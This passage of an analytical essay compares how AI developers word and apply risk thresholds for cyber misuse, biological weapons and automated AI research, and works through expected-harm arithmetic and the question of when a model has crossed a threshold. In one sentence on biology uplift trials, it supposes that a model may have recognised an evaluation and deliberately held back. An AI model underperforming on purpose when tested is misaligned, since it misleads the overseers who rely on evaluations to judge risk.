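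The objection is strong for conversations in which nobody mentions words. It is weaker for safety frameworks, in which companies openly define and revise terms, as Anthropic did in version 3.1 of its policy. In either case, one can ask whether the parties would still care about the word if they agreed on what to do. For example, if Oscar and Callie settle how much spice to add, they will probably stop arguing about "spicy".

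### "AI security", "alignment" and "control"

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, interviewed specialists and held a workshop to rank what the field of AI security should do next. A standard terminology came ninth for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important priorities. They describe competing uses of several words, including these:

| Word | One use | Another use |
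|---|---|---|
| AI security | Protecting AI systems from cyber threats | The effects of advanced AI on national security |
| Alignment | Alignment with a particular user | Alignment with the values of society |
| Control | The general problem of steering AI systems | Specific guardrails for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities |

An engineer might say that AI security improved this year because companies now guard their models better against theft. A defence analyst might say that it got worse because a hostile state has put AI into its weapons. If they use a separate term for each meaning, each can accept the other's claim. The dispute could return if a government set aside money for "AI security" and they disagreed about what to spend it on.

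Gekker and colleagues define AI security more broadly than the engineer does. Their definition includes protecting models from theft, testing whether models increase the risk of cyberattacks, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. A company could protect its models well against theft and also release one that makes cyberattacks much easier. A reader would learn little from a description of that company's AI security as "good" or "bad".

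Distinguishing the senses of "alignment" may still leave a moral disagreement. A model that writes a misleading advertisement at a user's request is aligned with the user but arguably not with society's values. Two people can agree on this and still disagree about whether the model should have refused. Anthropic's risk report instead defines alignment by the developer's intentions, so deciding whether the model is misaligned in that sense requires knowing how Anthropic wanted it to handle such requests.

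Researchers who clarify what they mean by "control" may still disagree about the future. Suppose one says that control is largely solved because today's agents follow instructions reliably, and another says that it is unsolved because nobody has guardrails that would contain a much more capable system. Both could be right about the systems they have in mind. But if only the first expects today's methods to keep working as models improve, they disagree about something that experiments can help settle.

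Gekker and colleagues propose a glossary that lists rival definitions side by side and explains where people use each one. They warn that some differences in terminology reflect real disagreements, which definitions cannot remove, and that standardising too early could suppress useful debate. The method of elimination helps to distinguish these disagreements from differences only in wording.

### What experts disagree about

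Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to measure how much of the debate about AI risk concerns facts, definitions or values. They released the study in December 2025 and revised it substantially in September 2026. The revised version covers almost every episode of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, from April 2018 to March 2026.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and to break the guest's arguments into premises, including unstated ones. There are five types of premise:

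- Factual premises describe the present or past.
- Forecasts describe the future.
- Causal premises describe how one thing brings about another.
- Definitional premises fix what a word covers.
- Evaluative premises call something good or bad.

The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on three topics, including pairs from guests who had never met. For each pair, they checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the conflicting premises and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root disagreement was resolved.

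The table compares each type's share of all premises with its share of root disagreements, averaged over pairs.

| Type | Existential risk: premises | Existential risk: roots | Jobs: premises | Jobs: roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

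Differences over definitions account for about 4% of root disagreements on existential risk and less than 1% on jobs. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about what will happen as AI develops. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks a catastrophic failure would leave no second chance.

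The third topic was AI's effect on human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, argued that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements but thought real human contact was better. Definitional and evaluative disagreements were both more common on this topic than their shares of premises would predict. Neither excess was statistically significant, so the data only weakly support the idea that this debate depends more on words and values.

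The result for existential risk is plausible partly because Koçak and colleagues report that an earlier project reached a similar one by a different method, bringing opposing experts together for months. The evidence for their own method is weaker. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments, found none invented, and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from summaries written by language models, so they could not have caught errors in those summaries. The human check also did not cover the later steps, which used models to determine which arguments conflict and why. In addition, the arguments came from podcast guests, who are not a representative sample of experts.

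Verbal disputes may be more common than the low figures for definitions suggest. If two conclusions only sound opposed, one person can hold both, so the pair should drop out before the models look for causes of the disagreement. The share of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments that dropped out was 18% for existential risk, 63% for jobs and 74% for relationships. Some of these pairs may simply have concerned different subjects, but Koçak and colleagues suspect that on relationships the two sides were often making different claims.

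### "Significant help" in the Opus 4.7 system card

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already give "significant help" on a literal reading of its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It added that this reading misses the risk it meant the threshold to capture.

Suppose Anthropic reports that a model has not crossed this threshold, and a critic replies that it literally has. We can split the disputed phrase into two senses. Help₁ is whatever an ordinary reader would call significant help, such as saving a specialist several days of reading. Help₂ is enough help to create the risk Anthropic had in mind. Any model that gives help₂ also gives help₁, but a model can give help₁ without giving help₂, so Anthropic and the critic can both be right.

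Anthropic's claim and the critic's contradict each other only if both use "crossed" in the same sense. Read literally, "not crossed" is false of any model that gives help₁, but on the intended reading, the critic's evidence about help₁ does not show that Anthropic is wrong. As long as both readings are admissible, the every-reading rule leaves "not crossed" undecided for a model that gives only help₁.

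The remaining dispute depends on the critic. Some critics may agree with Anthropic about the danger and want only clearer wording. Others may argue that a company should keep even a badly worded promise as written, and that Anthropic must therefore apply whatever safeguards the threshold triggers. These critics disagree with Anthropic about its obligations, not about the model. A critic who thinks the model gives help₂ contradicts Anthropic about the model, and needs evidence of what people can do with it.

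Appealing to intentions is risky because a developer could reinterpret any threshold its models were about to cross. Many models meet the literal wording, either because it was too broad from the start or because models have improved enough to reach a threshold that Anthropic set correctly. One way to tell is to apply the literal wording to the models that existed when Anthropic wrote it. If those models also gave significant help, the wording was probably too broad. If they did not, the literal threshold once separated weaker models from stronger ones, and Anthropic needs a better argument for setting it aside.

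Anthropic has revised its policy since April, and in the current version it suggests a 2023 baseline, which excludes help that the best models of that year already gave. But many newer models may help more than those did, and the baseline alone does not determine how much more is significant. A numerical threshold would, but Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological risk too limited to support one that all developers could share.

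## Translating thresholds for cyber and biological misuse

Cyberattacks happen every day, so there is much better evidence about them than about biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues used this evidence to look for a minimum threshold that every developer could adopt and outsiders could check. They converted the developers' wordings into a single unit, expected harm per year. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

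### Three policies on cyberattacks

The table shortens the wordings that Anterola and colleagues compared.

| Policy | Condition for reaching the threshold | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | None stated |
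| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | None stated |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No cyber threshold | None |

Google DeepMind kept its wording in version 3.1 of its framework. Anthropic's policy used to describe worrying cyber abilities, with the caveat that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, and had not restored it by version 3.4.

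The gap is only in the scaling policy. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law, and its capability tiers cover cyber offence. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes these tiers as "not explicitly linked" to thresholds.

Jackson and colleagues list Meta's thresholds separately from most others because Meta defines them by outcomes. But one of those outcomes, a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, is close to what OpenAI calls a capability. Meta's "outcome" is something an attacker achieves with the model, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on the resulting harm.

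A model can therefore be High without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Suppose a model can break into reasonably hardened networks unaided, and criminals use it for 10,000 extra attacks a year. If 20% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, the added harm is $100 million a year. If "severe scale" starts at $1 billion, the model is High but below Google DeepMind's threshold. The same model would reach that threshold if criminals launched ten times as many attacks.

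Google DeepMind first assesses a model as if it had no safeguards, so filtering the model's answers or vetting its users would not keep it below the threshold. The company considers safeguards and the scale of release later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The reverse case is less clear. A model could add severe harm by making skilled attackers much faster without automating anything. Whether such a model counts as High depends on the word "including" in OpenAI's definition, which seems to present automation as just one way of removing bottlenecks. On the wording alone, neither threshold implies the other.

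### April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Anterola and colleagues compare the two models' results on the simulated corporate network. A run is complete only if the agent finishes all 32 steps.

| Model | Average steps | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
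| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. It added safeguards, started a programme that gives vetted users more access, and published the test results in the system card. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed more runs than GPT-5.5, but this triggered nothing in Anthropic's scaling policy because the policy had no cyber threshold.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos anyway. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it gave the model to a group of organisations that secure critical software, as part of Project Glasswing.

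These claims do not contradict each other. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 was High, but Anthropic did not claim that Mythos Preview was below High or below a cyber threshold of Anthropic's own. Mythos Preview crossed no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy only because the policy has none.

Anterola and colleagues go further and conclude that Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of High. One way to argue for this from the network test is:

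1. GPT-5.5 is High.
2. Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the network test.
3. Any model that does at least as well on this test as a High model is itself High.
4. So Mythos Preview is High.

Line 3 is the bridge principle. It is plausible, but OpenAI's definition concerns real targets with reasonable defences. A real attacker has to find a way into the network, while every run of the test starts from the same fixed entry point. Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's policy, which did not mention OpenAI's levels.

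The companies differed in what they had promised. OpenAI had said in advance that a model rated High would need safeguards, so an outsider could check the release of GPT-5.5 against that promise. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview may have been at least as strict, but the company could have lifted them without breaking its scaling policy.

Since then, the companies' practices have converged more than their policies have. Anthropic issued three more versions of its policy by July without adding a cyber threshold. The threshold changes listed in its August risk report concern only AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. But in October, Anthropic described safeguards that block most cyber work on its generally available models, and opened three tiers of access for vetted security professionals. By then, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical.

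Anthropic's scaling policy would not prevent it from loosening those safeguards. The company's compliance framework might, depending on what each tier commits it to, because California can penalise a developer for not following its own published framework.

### What the network test can show

A model's score on the network test depends on its computing budget, which the testers measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anterola and colleagues report that performance improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that completes no runs at 100 million tokens might complete some at a billion. Attackers who can afford a larger budget aren't limited to the one used in the test, so a threshold that doesn't specify a budget is hard to apply.

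Anterola and colleagues therefore fix both the harness and the token budget, which they set at 100 million. Their lowest proposed floor is a rate of complete runs distinguishably above zero. No model from before 2026 had completed a run, so they see the first completions as a real change in what models can do. Higher floors would cover discovering unknown flaws and breaking into hardened targets. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed the lowest floor, and both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards.

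To stop one lucky run from deciding the matter, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed zero. Their chosen interval, Clopper–Pearson, doesn't prevent this, because its lower end is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. The rule therefore requires only one complete run, which is more likely the more runs there are. A model with a 5% chance of completing each run has a 40% chance of crossing the floor in 10 runs and a 92% chance in 50. They require testers to fix the number of runs in advance, but every developer would also have to use the same number.

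Ten runs each are also too few to rank the models with confidence. If chance alone decided which eight of the twenty runs succeeded, Mythos Preview would get six or more of the successes about 8% of the time. The two models completed the same number of steps on average. The results are good evidence that both models can finish the test, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview is better at it.

### Converting abilities into expected harm

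To get from test results to harm, Anterola and colleagues divide cyberattacks into ten types, from mass phishing to the disruption of critical infrastructure. For each type:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm per success. The harm added by AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over the ten types. They then scale this sum by their multiplier for release conditions.

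Ransomware attacks on large companies are one of the ten types. Without AI, the model assumes 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed, at 4 million dollars each:

50,000 × 0.5 × 4 million = 100 billion dollars

A model as capable as Mythos Preview is then assumed to bring 10% more attempts, and 60% of these succeed:

5,000 × 0.6 × 4 million = 12 billion dollars

Six of the ten runs were complete, which gives the 60%. Across all ten types, the baseline is $500 billion a year and the added harm is $67.9 billion. The next table shows the added harm, in billions of dollars a year, by release condition and baseline.

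| Release condition | Baseline of 100 | Baseline of 500 | Baseline of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public API with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The baseline is the best-supported input. It comes from a separate study of global cybercrime, which drew on security spending and surveys of victims in Britain and America. The study's 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, but most victims do not report to the FBI.

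Even this figure is not quite a baseline without AI, because the estimate dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025.

Almost everything else is a guess, as Anterola and colleagues say. They chose the numbers of attempts, the success rates and the harm per attack so that the ten types would add up to 500 billion. They also chose the increase in attempts and the multipliers for release conditions. The only measured input that describes an AI model is its score on the network test.

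### The assumptions that produce the answer

Only $18 billion of the $67.9 billion depends on the network test. With GPT-5.5's score, the total is $55.9 billion. For a model that completes no runs, it is still $49.9 billion, because most of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other simple attacks, whose figures do not depend on the test.

Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with a reference of $1 billion a year, adapted from California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The total for a model that fails every run would be about fifty times this reference if anyone could use the model without filters. Anyone who accepted both the totals and the reference would therefore have to set the floor well below the first complete run. Anterola and colleagues avoid this by basing the floor on the change in test results instead of the dollar figures, but that makes it a new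 shared threshold rather than a translation of the old ones.

The rest of the answer depends on bridge principles that connect what a model can do with what happens in the world:

- **Attackers succeed against large companies as often as the model completes the test.** Anterola and colleagues also estimated this success rate by multiplying the chances of each phase of an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. With the lower figure, the total falls to about 52 billion dollars.
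- **Only the extra attempts benefit from the model.** If existing attackers used it too, and their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm from ransomware at large companies would be 32 billion dollars instead of 12 billion.
- **Defenders gain nothing from AI.** If better defences cancelled half the added harm from the simplest attacks, the total would be 43 billion dollars. If they cancelled all of it, about 18 billion would remain.

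Anterola and colleagues consider one conclusion robust, that putting such a model on a public API would add more than a billion dollars a year. This holds under each of these changes alone and under the lowest baseline, but not when all the unfavourable assumptions are combined. The 8.4% success rate, complete protection against the simplest attacks and a baseline of 100 billion together give about 0.55 billion dollars. That combination is extreme, but every part of it appears in their discussion.

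The multipliers for release conditions matter even more. In the calculation, a model like Mythos Preview adds 0.32 billion dollars of expected harm a year if only vetted customers can use it. A model like GPT-5.5 on a public API with safety filters would add about 33 billion, roughly a hundred times as much. So if these release conditions roughly match those of April 2026, the company without a cyber threshold added far less expected harm than the company with one. But the vetted-access figure depends on guesses about how well vetting works. If vetting let through a little over three times as much misuse as Anterola and colleagues assume, the figure would exceed a billion dollars.

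The link between ability and harm also changes over time. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives this as a reason cyber thresholds are hard to set. New flaws keep appearing and defenders keep fixing old ones, so a translation between ability and harm that was accurate in April may be wrong by December.

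Comparison with Google DeepMind's threshold requires one more assumption, because its wording contains no dollar figure. A model like Mythos Preview exceeds "severe scale" if that means $1 billion a year but, at least with the central baseline, not if it means $100 billion. The threshold also concerns "high impact" attacks, so one could reasonably exclude millions of small frauds, which make up nearly three quarters of the total.

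With enough added assumptions, the conversion turns a claim about ability into a claim about harm, but it does not work in reverse, so it is not a translation in the logician's sense. Harm totalling 56 billion dollars could come from a model with GPT-5.5's score on the network test, or from a model that fails the test but makes phishing slightly more common. The conversion is useful for showing what the two sides would have to disagree about. If OpenAI calls a model High and Google DeepMind considers an equally able model below its own threshold, they can compare their estimates of attempts, success rates and harm to find where they differ.

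### Similar wording in biology

The developers' lower thresholds for biological weapons look much more alike. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the policies of six members and found slight variations on the same threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, make or use a biological threat. Current versions of the three main frameworks still roughly fit this description.

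| Policy | Who gets the help | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", made or obtained and then used |
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

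The policies agree less than they appear to. They set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help without quantifying it, and the Forum warns that this makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Google DeepMind describes the actors by their resources, while the other two companies describe them by their training. Anterola and colleagues treat these descriptions as similar, but a rich novice and a poor expert would count under different policies.

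The baselines differ too. OpenAI used a fixed baseline of 2021, while Amazon's, as of May 2025, was whatever other research and tools were publicly available. Suppose a company releases a model that helps novices a lot, and a competitor releases an equally helpful one a month later. The second model clearly exceeds the 2021 baseline but adds little to what the public already has. The Forum notes that a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting in this way but may become too rigid as the world changes.

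A model that significantly helps novices make and use a catastrophic biological weapon reaches Anthropic's threshold. It also reaches OpenAI's threshold, which covers helping novices make a known threat, if the weapon is of a known kind and the help is measured from the same baseline. A model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's, because it might help people make something they could not use.

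### Why biology has no common floor

Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological attacks, counting harm in casualties instead of dollars, but did not put numbers into it. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how often they succeed or how much harm they do. Estimates for cybercrime may be poor, but researchers can correct them as new data come in. For biology, they would have to rely on experts' judgements about events that have not happened.

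Most of the available tests also measure knowledge, which is not enough for an attack. An attack also requires materials and practical skill, and it fails if any of the three is missing. Models already do very well on knowledge tests. On one virology test, leading models scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. Studies of the whole task show much less benefit from using a model. A 2024 experiment by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet, though it used the models of the time.

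Anthropic has run trials that come closer to the whole task. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the warning threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both changes could be due to chance. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and held back.

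A simple example shows why a test of knowledge can mislead. Suppose a project succeeds only if its planning succeeds, which has a 10% chance, and its laboratory work succeeds, which has a 1% chance. The overall chance is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1%. A model that raises the chance of good planning to 90% raises the overall chance ninefold, to 0.9%, but the overall chance cannot exceed 1% unless the laboratory work also gets easier.

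For this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose that a future floor should require the ratio of success with AI to success without it to reach a preset minimum, for example 2, and that the improvement must come at the practical stages. The second condition matters more, because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so doubling the chance at any stage doubles the overall chance. This condition also requires estimates for each stage that nobody has yet produced in a form all the companies accept. It may not stay appropriate for long, since automated laboratories could turn practical obstacles into problems that a model can solve.

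The upper thresholds differ more. Google DeepMind has no biology threshold above uplift level 1, and in April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole process without human help. Anthropic rewrote its upper threshold in May 2026, after setting aside the literal reading of the old one in the Opus 4.7 system card. A model now meets it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team would not need to recruit one. A model that makes existing experts more productive but cannot replace them might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

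### "Not reached" and "treated as High"

In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's biological threshold. Earlier that year, OpenAI had said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its own High threshold, but treated the model as High as a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues report these assessments side by side, and a reader could easily take them for a disagreement.

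The two claims don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and different thresholds. They would be compatible even if both companies had assessed the same model against the same threshold. If one company said the model had not reached the threshold and the other said it was treating the model as if it had, both statements could be true, because the second describes only what the company does and would hold even if the model fell far short.

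The companies might still disagree about the evidence. If they had the same test results for M, Google DeepMind's verdict would suggest that the results were good enough to rule out that the threshold had been reached, while OpenAI's precaution would suggest that they were not, and those claims contradict each other. To show that the real verdicts conflict in this way, someone would need to establish that the two models are about equally capable, the thresholds are equally high, and the companies had similar evidence.

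Different labels may also hide similar behaviour. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model may soon reach one, and it can add safeguards at that point. OpenAI instead applies the higher label early as a precaution. Two companies could therefore protect equally risky models in the same way while one reports "not reached" and the other "treated as High".

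Anthropic used a third wording in May 2025, when it declared, also as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had provisionally crossed its lower threshold. Saying simply that Opus 4 "crossed" the threshold would be false if the model turned out to give novices little help, but it would still be true that OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High, no matter how little help GPT-5 gave.

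## Translating thresholds for automated AI research

If AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, each model could help build a better one, and people would have less time to prepare for every other danger. Nobody has seen this happen, so Anterola and colleagues compared the developers' thresholds as rates of progress instead of trying to estimate the harm. They concluded that one numerical floor already fits the wordings of all three main developers, which was not true for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

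### The three wordings

| Developer and version | Required speed | Compared with | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Double, observed or expected | The rate expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | Plausibly accounts for much of the doubling |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | A new generation of model in one fifth of the time, "sustainably for several months" | Equivalent progress in 2024 | The model causes the improvement |
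| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Developers have used the model to accelerate AI development |

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3. Its example of the shortened time is four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Version 2 was still in force in early December. Google DeepMind has since reorganised this risk domain in version 3.1, so the comparisons here apply to version 3.0.

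Anthropic has changed its wording most often. In version 3.0, the threshold was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean that AI's overall capabilities would improve twice as fast, and others took it to mean that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1 and replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect if AI contributed little to the research.

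Anterola and colleagues used version 3.2, which had only that one baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) added a second baseline, the fastest rate of progress over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress has held steady at 16 points a year on an index of AI capability, but would have slowed to 8 without AI tools. Progress is then double the expected rate, which meets version 3.2's threshold, but it is no faster than before, so it doesn't meet version 3.4's. Anthropic explained that progress might just be continuing at the same pace in such a case, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement". A true claim in June that Anthropic had crossed its threshold could therefore have become false by July without any change in its models.

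Anthropic's models would also cross its threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. This could happen without any speed-up if the models did the same work at the same pace.

### The equivalence derivation

Anthropic's "double" looks much weaker than OpenAI's "one fifth of the time", which means five times the usual speed. But Anthropic defines doubling over a year, and OpenAI asks only for several months. Anterola and colleagues compare the extra progress that each implies, meaning progress beyond what the baseline rate would have produced. If r is the baseline progress in a year, the argument runs:

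1. At Anthropic's rate, a year brings 2r of progress. The baseline would have brought r, so the extra progress is r.
2. At OpenAI's rate, m months bring 5r × m/12. The baseline would have brought r × m/12, so the extra progress is 4r × m/12, or r × m/3.
3. The two amounts are equal when m = 3.

For example, if the baseline is 1 index point a month, doubling that rate for a year produces 24 points instead of 12. Multiplying it by five for three months produces 15 points instead of 3. Both add 12 points.

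This version assumes that capability rises linearly. The result is the same if capability grows exponentially and extra progress is the ratio of the capability reached to the capability the baseline would have produced. For Anthropic's rate, the ratio after a year is e^(2r − r) = e^r. For OpenAI's rate, the ratio after m months is e^((5r − r) × m/12) = e^(rm/3). The two ratios are again equal at three months.

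The derivation depends on reading "several months" as three. If it meant two months, OpenAI's wording would imply two thirds as much extra progress as Anthropic's, and if it meant six, twice as much. The derivation also assumes that progress in 2024 ran at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, the period in Anthropic's older wording.

### Equal progress, different triggers

Two thresholds that require the same amount of extra progress can still give different results for the same events. The next table applies both to four possible years, again with a baseline of 1 point a month and with "several months" read as three. It covers only the rates, not their causes.

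| Speed relative to baseline | Points in the year | Anthropic's doubling | OpenAI's fivefold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times for 12 months | 24 | Reached | Not reached |
| 5 times for 3 months, then baseline | 24 | Reached | Reached |
| 4 times for 12 months | 48 | Reached | Not reached |
| 5 times for 3 months, then half the baseline | 19.5 | Not reached | Reached |

A steady doubling of the baseline does not reach OpenAI's rate, however long it lasts. Neither does four times the baseline for a whole year, though that produces three times as much extra progress as the derivation requires. Conversely, five times the baseline for three months and the baseline for the other nine averages exactly twice the baseline over the year: (5 × 3 + 1 × 9) / 12 = 2. OpenAI's rate, held for three months, therefore guarantees Anthropic's as long as progress in the rest of the year doesn't fall below the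 baseline.

This implication holds in only one direction, so it does not translate one threshold into the other. It is enough for a common floor, because a developer whose progress reaches the higher rate has also reached the lower one. Anterola and colleagues therefore based their floor on OpenAI's wording and proposed that it apply when a model makes progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

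The last row shows why the condition about the rest of the year matters. A burst of progress might use up the easy improvements and leave researchers with harder ones. OpenAI's word "sustainably" may rule out such a burst, but the company does not define the term.

The implication can also fail because the baselines differ. Developers have more computing power than they had in 2024, so they might now make faster progress even without help from AI. Suppose the 2024 rate was 1 point a month and today's rate without AI would be 1.5. A developer that spent three months at five times the 2024 rate and nine months at 1.5 points a month would gain 15 + 13.5 = 28.5 points in a year. Anthropic's doubling would require 2 × 12 × 1.5 = 36. The developer could therefore satisfy OpenAI's condition on speed without satisfying Anthropic's, even though its progress never fell below either baseline.

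### Did Claude Mythos Preview cross the threshold?

Anterola and colleagues apply their floor by measuring progress on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. They compare a developer's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier. Because this comparison relies on release dates, a developer could make its progress look slower by holding a model back, so they suggest outside audits.

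The test case was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, using scores from its system card. Mythos Preview scored 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, from 24 November 2025. The baseline was the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

- Baseline: 16 / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year.
- Mythos Preview: 16 / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year.
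- Ratio: 43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66.

Claude Opus 4.6 came between the two newer models, but only 61 days before Mythos Preview. Measured from Opus 4.6, the ratio is 3.29. From either starting point, Mythos Preview's ratio is below the floor of five.

Anterola and colleagues stop there. The comparisons in the rest of this part are not theirs, but they use the same scores.

On the bare rates, a ratio of 2.66 means that Anthropic had exceeded its own required speed (twice as fast) but not OpenAI's (five times as fast). These verdicts don't contradict each other, because they apply different thresholds to the same data. They are also fairly robust to small errors in the scores, which Anterola and colleagues may have introduced by reading them off the system card. If every score were off by a point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would still lie between about 2.1 and 3.4.

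The verdict changes if only progress beyond the baseline counts. At the baseline rate, 134 days would have brought 6 points, so Mythos Preview represents about 10 points of extra progress. By the derivation, both thresholds require extra progress equal to a year at the baseline rate, or 16.4 points, so Anthropic had reached neither. At the same pace, it would have needed about 219 days to reach that total, still without approaching five times the baseline rate.

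So even Anthropic's threshold can lead to two answers, because its definition of doubling, two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, can be read in two ways. It could describe only a speed, as "60 kilometres an hour" can describe a ten-minute drive, or it could require that speed to last a year. But Anthropic also counts expected progress, so an assessor in April who expected the new pace to last could have considered the doubling reached on either reading.

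If "substantially" in Google DeepMind's wording could reasonably mean either double or five times, a ratio of 2.66 is undecided under the every-reading rule. Anterola and colleagues call their floor of five compatible with this wording because the wording doesn't specify an amount. A floor of two would be compatible for the same reason, so the wording does not independently support five.

### Whether AI caused the speed-up

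All three thresholds require AI to have contributed to the faster progress. A company that doubled its speed by hiring more people or buying more chips would not cross any of them. The index measures only how much the models improved, so it cannot distinguish progress due to AI from progress due to more staff or chips.

Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that the gains it could identify came from human research, done without significant help from the AI models of the time. If that is right, Anthropic had not crossed its threshold in April, even with progress at 2.66 times the baseline. Readers could not check this explanation because Anthropic left the details of the research out of the card, though it gave external reviewers more information.

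Anterola and colleagues suggest two indirect checks. One is whether models are also improving unusually fast on tests of AI research. The other is whether the developer suddenly used more computing power, which could explain the progress even if AI didn't contribute to it. They also argue that faster progress may justify stronger safeguards whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for cyberattacks and other dangers.

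A model's score is also weak evidence of how much that model speeds up research, because most of the work behind the score came before the model was available to help. If AI made progress up to Mythos Preview unusually fast, the speedup came from earlier models. The effect of Mythos Preview would appear in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay and think it makes their floor less likely to register a crossing too early.

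The developers also require different degrees of proof. OpenAI requires that the model cause the improvement, while Anthropic requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of it. If AI is known to have caused a fivefold speed-up, it also plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, so OpenAI's condition is stricter here too. But Anthropic also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. A fivefold speed-up that researchers expected to level off could meet OpenAI's condition without meeting this one. So although reaching OpenAI's rate implies reaching Anthropic's, meeting OpenAI's complete threshold does not imply meeting Anthropic's.

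### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

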